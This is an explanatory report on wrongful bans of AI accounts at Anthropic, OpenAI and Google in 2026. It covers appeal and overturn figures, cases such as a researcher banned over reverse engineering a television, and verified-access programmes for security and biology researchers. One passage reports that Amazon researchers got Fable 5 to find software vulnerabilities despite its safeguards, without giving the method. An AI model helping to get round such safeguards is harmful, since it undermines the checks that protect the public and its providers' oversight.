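The 1.2 million estimate is probably too high. A person who has lost a paid subscription and months of work has more reason to appeal than someone who opened an account to abuse it. Many banned accounts may also belong to people who register them in bulk and replace the ones they lose. If 9 million of the bans were on such accounts, all correct and none appealed, applying the same 10.6% to the remaining 2.4 million would give about 250,000 wrongful bans.

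Other reasons suggest that the figures understate wrongful bans. An innocent user of a free account may find it easier to switch to another chatbot than to write an appeal, especially if the notice makes no specific accusation. Some people may not trust the company to read what they write. Reviewers also miss errors, and an appellant who does not know the evidence can do little to help them find one. Some appeals from June 2026 may still have been waiting when Anthropic updated its figures on 23 July, so they would count as appeals but not yet as successes.

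The true number is very probably above 42,000, since otherwise almost every wrongly banned person would have had to appeal and win. Whether it is nearer 100,000 or a million depends mostly on how many banned accounts belonged to real people who wanted them back. Anthropic could learn much more by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed. If the reviewers found 100 of 1,000 bans to be wrong, the share of all bans that were wrong by their standards would very probably be between 8% and 12%.

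Overturn rates can be misleading, as figures from other online services show. Large platforms in the European Union must report the complaints they receive about their moderation decisions, most of which concern posts and products. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions. Maynard calculated a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

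Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest available thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it probably also depends on who complains. Treating it as an error rate would make Anthropic in early 2026 about as accurate as YouTube and far more accurate than SHEIN. SHEIN reversed more than nine in ten of the decisions that were challenged, but it is unlikely to get that share of all its decisions wrong. Its sellers probably complain mainly when they can prove their case. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same half-year, so many weak complaints probably keep its rate down.

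The rate also depends on who decides. By Maynard's count, independent dispute bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 cases they decided in that period, though these were a tiny and probably unusual selection of disputes. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms fail to supply the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. An outside ruling for the user may therefore sometimes mean only that the platform did not show its evidence.

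### What the figures leave out

Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason. The closest figure it publishes is a separate count of its reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material. It made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, most of them after uploaded images matched known material. Even if every report came with a ban, these would make up only about one ban in 750. The rest could be for fraud, hacking, or using Anthropic's services from a country or with software it doesn't allow, and the chance of a mistake surely differs among these reasons.

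The company does not publish how long appeals take either. It counts a ban overturned after 15 hours the same as one overturned after three months, although the user may have lost a job or a client during the longer wait. If it published the median waiting time and the number of appeals still open, readers could tell whether the users who told Molina about months of silence were unusual.

Anthropic also gives no figures on how its Safeguards team divides appeals between staff and software, so it is unclear how many a person reads. Classifiers detect the violations, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers only part of the Claude.ai service. Human review of every appeal would be feasible. The 398,000 appeals come to about 2,200 a day, and at ten minutes each, 46 people working eight-hour shifts could handle them, with extra staff to cover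 weekends.

Finally, the totals combine paid and free accounts. Anthropic loses income when it bans a paying customer by mistake, so it has a commercial reason to be careful that hardly applies to free users. When it prepared to sell shares to the public, the company estimated that customers who violated its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The 11.4 million bans may therefore include valuable customers as well as throwaway accounts. Separate overturn rates for each group would show whether paying users get more accurate decisions or just appeal more.

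Despite these gaps, Anthropic discloses more about bans than its two main competitors. The figures for the first half of 2026 on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to NCMEC. The page has no worldwide total for bans, appeals or reversals.

OpenAI publishes data on its moderation in the European Union, including complaints from ChatGPT users, but the data are hard to compare with Anthropic's figures. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings as suspensions, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. The number of suspensions is therefore higher than the number of people who lost access.

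OpenAI's written commitments to individual users are cautious too. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company writes that it "may notify" people of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision on appeal. It does commit to reversing the penalty if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that it can act against users who misuse the complaints process, which might deter innocent users who are unsure of the rules.

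Google discloses even less about AI accounts. No AI Lockout's *Public Data* page, which compares the three companies, lists no count of AI account bans or appeals for Google. The campaign has an interest in finding gaps, but its list does include figures for other Google products. In November 2025, Google announced that it now resolved 99% of advertisers' suspension appeals within 24 hours. Under European rules, it also reports how many complaints YouTube and Google Shopping uphold. For Google Search, it disclosed 17.8 million complaints in the second half of 2025 but no outcomes.

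Google has also reversed AI bans in bulk without saying how many. A subscriber to its most expensive AI plan asked for a review after losing access to Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. In Wilson0910's forum thread, *Antigravity service disabled*, Google's staff replied that they were rolling out a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts".

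## Wrongful bans reversed at OpenAI and Google in 2026

Two cases from late 2026 reveal more than totals of overturned bans about how a company comes to recognise a particular mistake, because the affected users complained in public. In October, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who had been studying the software of a Samsung television, then reopened it 11 days later with an apology. In November, Google disabled a developer's entire Google account and restored it within a day.

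### The researcher with the Samsung television

The researcher, who posts on X as log4j, was using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for reverse engineering. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished product works, often by turning its machine code back into something a person can read. Many people were using AI for this that autumn. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes owners removing ads from smart TVs and reviving gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned.

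The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the fullest account of the ban in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). On 23 October, two days after log4j published details of the television project, OpenAI told the researcher it had deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse". Log4j said they had also lost about $500 of credit and their saved usage resets. The researcher swore that they had never used OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities to attack or to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities. They said they had done all the work locally, on a television they owned.

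On 26 October the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni, who posts as roon, replied to Eric S. Raymond, a veteran open-source programmer who had attacked the AI companies' safety policies. Gogineni wrote that blocks of this kind were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

Log4j stayed locked out for another eight days. On the evening of 3 November the researcher posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The company apologised and confirmed that it had fully restored access.

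If the screenshot is genuine, OpenAI has admitted that the closure was a mistake. The $500, the content of the conversations and the ownership of the television are less certain, because log4j is the only source for them. 凤凰网 treats the television project as the cause of the ban, which is plausible given the timing, but it notes that the email never mentions reverse engineering. Gogineni's remark was about such blocks in general.

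An OpenAI engineer described the existing policy in a post on X and said the company was enforcing it badly, so 凤凰网 goes too far when it concludes that OpenAI has officially approved any reverse engineering without malicious intent. Neither the post nor the email defines what the classifier will allow from now on, so the next person who uses Codex to reverse engineer a television has little to rely on. A week after the apology, Koebler reported that other users besides Log4j had received warnings or restrictions after asking Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code.

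The "difficult decision boundaries" Gogineni describes are real, because the most useful fact for telling a curious owner from an attacker is who owns the device, and the code does not include that information. OpenAI offers wider access to security professionals it has vetted, but a hobbyist may not think to apply.

Koebler found that some of these users are moving to models they can run on their own computers, where no company can close their accounts. Companies also can't monitor those models for real attacks, so a provider that wrongly bans someone may lose some of its ability to see how people use AI, as well as a subscription.

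### OpenAI's appeal route

OpenAI asks banned users to appeal through the link in the email that announced the ban. Users who cannot open it can use a web form, and those who never received it have to contact support by chat. Unlike Anthropic's form, this route does not require logging in with the banned account.

Users who appeal must provide a user ID, an organisation ID and any relevant context about how they used the service. If they suspect someone broke into their account, OpenAI asks for dates and details of any charges they do not recognise, including the issuing bank and the last four digits of the card.

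These questions work well when an account has been stolen, since unfamiliar charges on a bank statement are decent evidence that someone else used the account. They are much less useful to a user like log4j, who accepts having typed every word but disputes that it was abuse. That user gets one open request for context, and can't answer it well without knowing which conversation the company objected to.

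OpenAI promises to reply "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline, while the blocklist operators' code requires a reply within seven days. 凤凰网 does not report whether log4j used the appeal form, so the 11 days may reflect the form, the publicity or an internal review of similar bans.

### What banned users say is missing

Complaints on OpenAI's user forum give only the banned person's side, and a real offender could write much the same post. The complaints still help show what someone who appeals can and cannot learn.

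A recruiter in the security industry, posting as tanwe, described one such ban in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The recruiter had been pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to match them with jobs, and the CVs contained phrases such as "penetration testing" and "exploit development". OpenAI closed the account for cyber abuse, then rejected the appeal with a standard message and said it would consider no further requests.

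Other users had received the same sentence, so tanwe concluded that no person had read the appeal, but identical wording doesn't prove that, since a reviewer with hundreds of cases would probably use a template too. The message gave no reason for the rejection, so the recruiter could not tell whether a person had considered the appeal. An OpenAI employee then answered the forum post and moved the complaint to a support ticket, so posting in public at least reopened a conversation that the formal process had closed.

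The second complaint, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, comes from the developer jungwuk, whom OpenAI banned over a far graver accusation. Jungwuk at first blamed a chat moderation bot that ran through the same account. The bot's instructions told it to delete sexual content involving children, and jungwuk suspected that a classifier had mistaken the rule for a request for such content. After OpenAI rejected the appeal, jungwuk instead blamed a translation tool on a Minecraft server that also passed players' messages through the account, and said one malicious player had written something abusive.

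The change of story could look suspicious, but an innocent person who knew the category of the offence and not the message would probably also change their story as they kept guessing. If the user's second explanation is right, the account resembled a shared internet address, with many strangers behind one identity. jungwuk offered a log of the server's chat and asked someone at OpenAI to compare its timestamps with the flagged request. The check would be quick, although a reviewer would also need some assurance that the log was authentic. The user reports that OpenAI stopped replying.

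OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold the flagged text, much as blocklist operators hide their spam traps. An abuser who learned which message triggered a ban could work out which earlier ones had gone undetected. But with just the date of the offence, jungwuk would have known which of the two tools to investigate. The notice also referred to a previous warning, which jungwuk searched for but could not find.

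EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* describes further reports from Saturday 7 November, which it presents as unverified. Users said they had lost $200-a-month Pro subscriptions, shared team accounts and free API accounts. One said they had used a Pro account for five years. Some of the closures may have been correct, since inappropriate account sharing breaches OpenAI's terms.

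Most of these users said they got no email and learned of the closure from the login screen. If so, they also didn't get the link that normally starts an appeal. A developer reported losing access to years of chats and stored memories. Without an export like Anthropic's, users have to contest a ban using only what they remember of their chats.

### Google's suspension of 28 November

Three weeks later, the developer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot of a notice that Google had disabled his account. The notice said Google believed that someone, possibly a bot, had created or used the account alongside several others to break its policies (Faisal, 2026, *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*). TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that Dunnagan had opened the account a few years earlier.

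The banned account was a secondary one that Dunnagan had been trying to use with Google's coding tool Antigravity. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Dunnagan said Antigravity required an identity check before giving access to its models, and that the ban came while he was trying to complete the check.

Millions of people saw the post, and many developers took it as proof that they could lose their email because of a Gemini subscription. Steve Ruiz, founder of the software company tldraw, wrote that he was now "terrified" of using his, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind replied, "we will fix, you have my word". Google restored Dunnagan's account within a day of the first post.

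On 30 November the company said publicly that the suspension "was a mistake on our part" and had nothing to do with AI usage. Its automated systems look for signs that someone has hijacked or is abusing an account, and in rare cases they flag a legitimate user.

Faisal reports Dunnagan's explanation that the account had been idle for a long time before he activated a trial on it. This would make sense as a warning sign, because a thief who took over a forgotten account would also start using it suddenly. It also makes Google's denial a little narrower than it sounds. Google did not punish Dunnagan for anything he had asked a model to do, but he started using the account again to try an AI product, and that may well have been part of what looked unusual.

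Google's main remedy, which it began to introduce on 1 December, will let more people with suspended accounts lift the suspension themselves by entering a code sent by text message. This is close to the self-service removal that many blocklists offer.

A text message check shows that the user has a particular phone. This is strong evidence against hijacking if the number was already on the account, but weaker evidence against the accusation in Dunnagan's notice, because someone who registers accounts in bulk can also get phone numbers in bulk. Google would have to catch those people again quickly, as blocklist operators do when they relist an address. The check would not have helped log4j, because their identity was never in question.

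Google also said that it does not delete emails, photos or files during a temporary suspension. TechSpot reports that some users on X disputed this, saying they had recovered suspended accounts and found files and messages missing. Nobody has verified those claims, but if they are true, even a quick restoration did not fully undo the harm to those users.

### How much a Google penalty can take away

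A user banned from Claude or Codex loses an AI tool and whatever they stored in it. A Google account may also hold their email, photos and documents, and they may need it to reset passwords elsewhere. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, complained that Google could take all this away with "No warning. No due process." Others recommended opening a disposable account before trying a new Gemini model. This is a sensible precaution, but it also creates more of the kind of new account that Google has reason to suspect of fraud.

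A second complaint that weekend involved a penalty that spread between services. The developer Ed Andersen wrote that he had tried to pay for fried chicken with his Android phone, and that Google had then frozen his payments account. The freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising service for website owners, which in turn suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. As Sharma points out, Andersen never said he had lost his whole Google account, though people who shared the post soon gave that impression. Elon Musk called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Kilpatrick said he had contacted Andersen directly.

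In its statement, Google responded to the fear about Gemini. It said that when someone breaks its rules on prohibited use of Gemini or Antigravity, its standard approach is to warn them first and then disable only that service, not the rest of their Google account.

This is a good rule for policy breaches, since a bad prompt is hardly a reason to lock someone out of their photographs. But Google calls it a standard approach, which leaves room for exceptions, and its page for developers who use Gemini models still allows a permanent closure to cover other Google services. The rule also would not have helped Dunnagan, because his suspension came from the anti-hijacking system. Locking everything is justified there, since closing only the coding tool would leave the victim's email open to a thief who controls the account. Fixing that kind of mistake requires fewer false alarms or a faster way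 to restore access.

Google's record from earlier in the year is also mixed. In February it cut off subscribers, many paying $250 a month, who had connected their Antigravity logins to OpenClaw, a third-party agent program. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google sent no warning emails before the bans. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said that a surge of such traffic had degraded the service for everyone else, and that in many of the blocked accounts more than 90% of the activity came from outside the product.

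Mohan said Google had cut off only Antigravity. Some users replied that they had also lost command-line access to Gemini, and a few said Google had disabled their entire accounts. One of these posted an email to that effect, which cited a policy violation but did not mention OpenClaw. A Google account can fail several automated checks at once, so that user might have failed a separate one, as Dunnagan later did, but someone locked out of everything would have had no way to tell.

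Mohan at first offered a way back only to "eligible" users, but on 27 February Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. Google kept the ban on these tools and now named OpenClaw and two other programs in its published guidance. The restoration was closer to an amnesty than to an admission that the flags were wrong. Most of the users had done what Google said, but they could fairly object that the terms had not spelled out the ban and that a warning would have been enough.

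Some cases remained unresolved after the amnesty. In the forum thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, one user wrote that a setting left over from an old test had made OpenClaw switch automatically from another company's model to Antigravity. Another asked whether the mass restoration would include people Google had banned in the last day or two.

### Faults that hit many users at once

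Log4j and Dunnagan each had to persuade a company that it had misjudged one person. When the detection system breaks, the company can find the affected accounts in its own records and restore them together, as the blocklist code recommends.

On 5 June, OpenAI reversed its mistaken suspensions of an unknown number of users. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice, records that OpenAI restored the users and emailed them about their accounts and subscriptions. They don't seem to have needed to appeal. Pulsetic timed the incident at 2 hours 42 minutes, while Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), from another monitoring service, gives 16 hours 50 minutes, ending the following morning. Both times are a small fraction of log4j's wait.

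OpenAI did not explain in its closing message how it discovered the fault. Public complaints are unlikely to have alerted it, since Pulsetic received at most one user report an hour, although people may have complained elsewhere. OpenAI could easily see a sudden jump in suspensions or failed logins on its own monitors.

In February, a fault at OpenAI sent some users of GPT-5.3-Codex, one of its coding models, to a different model. Here too, an individual appeal would have been the wrong remedy, because correcting the routing returns everyone to the right model at once. This kind of error is harder to notice than a ban, which users discover immediately. Users whose requests go to another model may just think the answers have got worse.

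Washenko (2026), in *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*, reported on 7 July that a bug might have led to about 8,200 wrongful bans on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The earliest bans were at least five weeks old by then.

Slow faults like this are hard to catch through appeals. If the bans were spread evenly from the start of May, there would have been roughly 120 a day, which a service of Discord's size could easily overlook among its correct bans. Each appellant would claim to have done nothing wrong, as guilty users also do. A reviewer who reopened one account would have no reason to suspect the other 8,199 unless the company tracked which detection rule had produced each overturned ban. A cluster of successful appeals against one rule strongly suggests that the rule is faulty and that the company should review the rule's other bans,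 whether or not those users appealed.

### What decided how quickly users got back in

Publicity probably helped Dunnagan. TechSpot notes that Google intervened quickly once the post had spread, while lesser-known users have to go through the official process. Patricio Molina, whose company Belo got its Claude accounts back 15 hours after a ban, had also complained publicly.

But log4j had publicity too, and OpenAI still took another eight days to restore the account after one of its engineers, within three days of the ban, had described such blocks as accidents. Kilpatrick's promise may have carried more weight inside Google than the engineer's comment did inside OpenAI, or Google may have felt more pressure because millions of people were reading that they could lose their email over its AI subscription.

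Google's mistake was also easier to check than OpenAI's. Google had to decide whether a real person controlled an account, which a phone or an identity document can settle in minutes. OpenAI had to decide whether a long series of technical conversations amounted to an attack, and then perhaps whether to treat similar users the same way. One case of each kind is not enough to separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the publicity.

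The cases that reach the news are also a misleading sample. A person who fills in a form and gets an account back the next morning has little reason to write about it. Anthropic alone overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, while only a handful of AI bans made headlines, so ordinary appeals must restore far more accounts than viral posts do. Without waiting times from any of the three companies, we cannot tell how many days a viral post saves.

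Whatever its size, the advantage goes to people who have an audience and an accusation they can bear to repeat. Log4j could talk publicly about a television, but someone whom a classifier has wrongly linked to child abuse would have to attach that accusation to their own name to get the same attention. Most would surely rather lose the account.

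## Verified access for people whose legitimate work looks like abuse

The researcher banned over the Samsung television had to convince OpenAI of a fact that the conversations didn't show. Professional security testers have the same problem with many of their requests. Anthropic notes that penetration testing and exploit development imitate attacks by design, and that legitimate work differs in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

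When a classifier flags legitimate work that looks like abuse, it has often classified the request correctly, so the user can't win an appeal by showing that it made a mistake. Even if a reviewer restores a security tester's account, the tester's next request for an exploit will look like the last one and can be flagged again. A verified access programme addresses this by checking who users are in advance and then relaxing some safeguards for them.

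### Which blocks verification can lift

Anthropic sorts security work on Claude Fable 5 into four groups. One group, prohibited use, includes ransomware, spyware and command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct infected machines. Anthropic blocks this work because it helps attackers far more than defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software. Another group, high-risk dual use, covers penetration testing, break-ins and exploit development. Anthropic intended to block this work for everyone until it could limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

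The other two groups worry Anthropic less. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic still blocked a large fraction of this work as a safety margin. Benign use includes debugging, patching and reading logs, and Anthropic considers a block on any of these a probable false positive.

A programmer blocked while debugging therefore needs the block corrected, whereas a penetration tester needs to be verified. But the boundary between these cases can shift. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classed reverse engineering of malware as benign. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its general models, and advised professionals whose work was blocked to apply for verification. A blocked malware analyst could reasonably either report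 a mistake or apply for verification.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and security professionals were complaining about it by the next day. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) collected their examples for TechCrunch in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said the model rejected anything even tangentially about security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, of the security startup Tolmo, reported that merely asking for secure code triggered a switch to a weaker model. Another researcher had the same trouble with a code review.

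Suiche thought the safeguards reacted to keywords. This is probably wrong, because Anthropic's classifiers are AI models, though a very cautious classifier could look much the same from outside. Suiche also argued that it was better to catch too many people at launch and relax the safeguards later.

Anthropic did not dispute that it was blocking harmless work, and in a statement that month it cited the complaints as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company had made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could release the model's other abilities widely, and that it knew this would frustrate users.

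Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it described this work as routine defence. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

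When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, three weeks after the complaints, it blocked more legitimate work than before. Anthropic had strong reasons to make that choice, because a government had just taken its model off the market over requests that got through, while researchers whose work was blocked could only complain on X.

The company later relaxed the rules, as Suiche had expected. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on safeguards, among other things. By October, anyone could use the general models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code.

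### Anthropic's three tiers

The Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 with one level of access, which was free. Applicants filled in a form describing their defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted blocks on high-risk dual use but never on prohibited use. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version with three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. The conditions below come from the help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

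| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

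Individuals need a paid plan and a physical passport, driving licence or similar photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm must show one recognised proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The US government helps review every application for the top tier.

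Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The programme's first application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose contracts ruled out retention. The current rules admit some of them, if they already hold an exemption for Fable or Mythos and use the models internally.

Approved users can still be blocked. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to a successful applicant, limits the approval to one account and the uses described in the application. It links to a form for escalating suspected false positives and promises that staff will review the specific block. This review is much easier than an ordinary appeal because the company has already decided that the person is a genuine tester, so the reviewer only has to check whether the request fits the approved work.

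Anthropic gives applicants it refuses a less suitable remedy. In July the company wrote that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. On its current page, it tells refused applicants to apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. That works for someone who forgot a certificate but does little for someone whose reviewer misjudged adequate evidence.

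The freelance programmer from the first section could get Defense Access as an individual, but that tier doesn't include writing exploits. A registered business with a recent CVE credit could apply for the Red Team tier. Without such proof, the business would have to be at least a year old, advertise its testing services, supply a redacted contract, report or client reference, and have at least two certified testers. The programmer works alone and so wouldn't meet the last requirement.

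Even a successful application would cover only the programmer's own systems and independent research. Work for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week, and a programmer who serves clients without it can be removed from the programme. The client's contract is therefore not enough for verification, even though it might have won the programmer's appeal and is the best evidence that the client authorised the attack.

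### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue users face fewer blocks on defensive work with GPT-5.6 Sol. Red requires separate approval and gives access to the specialist model GPT-5.6 Cyber. Individuals can go through an identity check, and large customers can instead deal with OpenAI as an organisation. OpenAI says an approval covers only one person or service, in a particular project, with a particular model and product.

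The specialist models may be valuable more for what they let users do than for any extra skill. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that an earlier one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, reproduced 85.6% of known vulnerabilities in a test, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. If that gap is typical, an applicant OpenAI refuses mainly loses permission to use abilities the ordinary model already has.

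OpenAI's refusals are also final for now. Its help page states that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals", and that support staff can neither change nor explain a result. Anthropic lets applicants try again after a week.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited some of those users to verify again under the current requirements, without promising approval. The fault had presumably let through people whom OpenAI had not properly checked, so some withdrawals may have been right. But any legitimate researcher among those users lost access because of OpenAI's error and had to prove their eligibility again to regain it.

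Approved customers can still lose access for seven days while OpenAI reviews suspicious activity. The company warns that it may occasionally flag legitimate research because it is still calibrating the system. Customers can ask support to restore access sooner, but OpenAI will not reconsider a failed verification, which has no end date.

### Biologists

Verified access began earlier in biology. When Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for its most capable models in 2025, it exempted some users from the classifiers after staff vetted their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security.

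Fable 5's broad block on biology reopened the question of verified access in June 2026. After the August update, Anthropic said the model was still not usable for professional biology and drug development, and promised researchers verified access. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive biology safeguards. Approval for security work doesn't count towards this program, so researchers who work in both fields have to qualify separately for each.

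OpenAI's biology schemes are for institutions. It offers vetted organisations access to its main models for legitimate life science work after they describe themselves and their intended use. Its specialist model is open to business customers and to academic laboratories at US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. An older scheme is limited to selected institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for beneficial research. None of these routes seems to suit a biologist between jobs, or one at a university outside the United States that has no business contract with OpenAI.

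### How independent researchers have fared

Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it refuses. The evidence on approval consists of a few accounts by people who got in.

The most detailed account is from AppSec Santa, a one-person research practice that tracks software security tools. In spring 2026, its author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to explain how a computer worm stole login tokens from AI coding tools, including Claude Code itself. A classifier blocked the request. One day in May, the author applied for verification at noon, citing published research on the worm, and received approval at 3:27 that afternoon. Claude then answered essentially the same question in full. The author reconstructed the wording from memory, but if the account is right, the only change was in what Anthropic knew about the person asking.

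In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton reports waiting a few days for the same kind of approval. AppSec Santa lists three companies that announced theirs in May, but doesn't give their waiting times. These accounts show that independent researchers could get approved quickly without a firm behind them. They can't show how often such applicants fail, because companies advertise approvals and few applicants would publicise a refusal.

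Both researchers also applied under the old rules, when a single approval could cover basic penetration testing. Someone who applies alone today gets stronger models but a narrower range of permitted work. The published rules now favor firms over individuals, whatever the refusal rates are.

### Email's lists of trusted senders

Email has a similar tool, the allowlist, which is a published list of addresses whose mail deserves more trust. Mail servers query it as they would a blocklist and can let a listed sender's messages skip some filtering.

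The editors of one public allowlist admit addresses when they have reason to believe that the owner deals with abuse promptly and responsibly. Applicants must show that they control the address, their registration details must not be anonymous or outdated, and the editors check for past spam. The editors also assign a level of trust. A company that closely controls its own staff's mail can rank higher than a provider that anyone can join.

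Anthropic's tiers resemble these levels, and in both schemes the operator makes the final decision. No one has a right to be on the allowlist, and Anthropic may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither scheme is meant to help someone already in trouble. Being on a blocklist is not enough reason to be added to the allowlist, and it usually counts against the applicant.

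Being left off an allowlist matters much less in email, though. An ordinary sender who isn't on one still gets most mail through, because receiving servers filter unknown senders instead of rejecting them all. A penetration tester without verification is blocked by default. A place on the email allowlist also depends on how senders have behaved, whereas the AI programmes rely heavily on identity documents, certificates and company records. AI companies could consider past behaviour too, since they hold years of some customers' conversations. But a patient attacker could build up a harmless history before misusing their access, and a single serious misuse may do far more damage than a burst of spam.

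The allowlist's rules on removal would transfer more easily. Its users accept some spam from trusted networks in exchange for fewer false positives. The editors can lower a member's trust level instead of removing the member, and they weigh complaints against the number of addresses the member has. Similarly, a team of 75 testers will set off more alarms than an equally careful team of three. Anthropic says it may narrow access as well as withdraw it, but doesn't say whether it allows for team size.

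### Exclusion, privacy and stolen accounts

Many capable security researchers have no employer, certificate or registered company. The AI companies can reply that individuals are easier to impersonate and harder to hold responsible, and that Defense Access covers much of what independent researchers do, including bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. This is a fair answer for defensive work. It is weaker for freelance testers, because the number of certified colleagues a tester has is poor evidence of whether a client agreed to a test. Anthropic could accept a signed authorisation, confirm it with the client, and restrict the approval to that client's systems.

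Identity is limited evidence for large firms too. A passport shows who someone is, and a certificate shows that they know how to attack a system, but neither shows that the target's owner gave permission. In-house teams in the Red Team tier must confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but Anthropic largely has to take their word for it. Verification mainly adds accountability, since a person who has handed over a passport has more to lose from lying.

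Accountability requires records, which reduce privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes verified access as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. This overstates what members get, because some blocks remain. The loss of privacy also affects people who never agreed to it. A tester's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's systems, and Anthropic requires by default that its staff be able to review flagged conversations. The company plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would help large customers first. Keeping records can also protect innocent users, because a reviewer needs the conversation to correct a wrongful flag.

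A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so both companies have set strict login rules. OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to set up a physical security key by 1 September. Anthropic now makes Defense Access members replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys and require login methods that resist phishing. Red Team members must also run background checks and use devices their organisation controls.

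These measures should stop most thieves, though not a dishonest employee. Continued blocks on the most destructive activities limit what either could do. But some of the rules can hurt innocent members. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 Red Team users, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit, so one administrator's mistake can stop the whole team's work.

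### The company as gatekeeper

Anthropic's published grounds for refusal cover more than an applicant's honesty. It also considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates and whether someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm refused on these grounds has no misconduct to disprove, and a certificate would not help it.

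The risks are real, since a government could order a local company to share its account. Anthropic also has a good reason for requiring its approval for each security service or product that members build on its models, because one verified firm could otherwise sell unblocked access to anyone. But the rule gives a supplier power over which security companies can do business, and products whose customers can prompt the model directly are not yet eligible.

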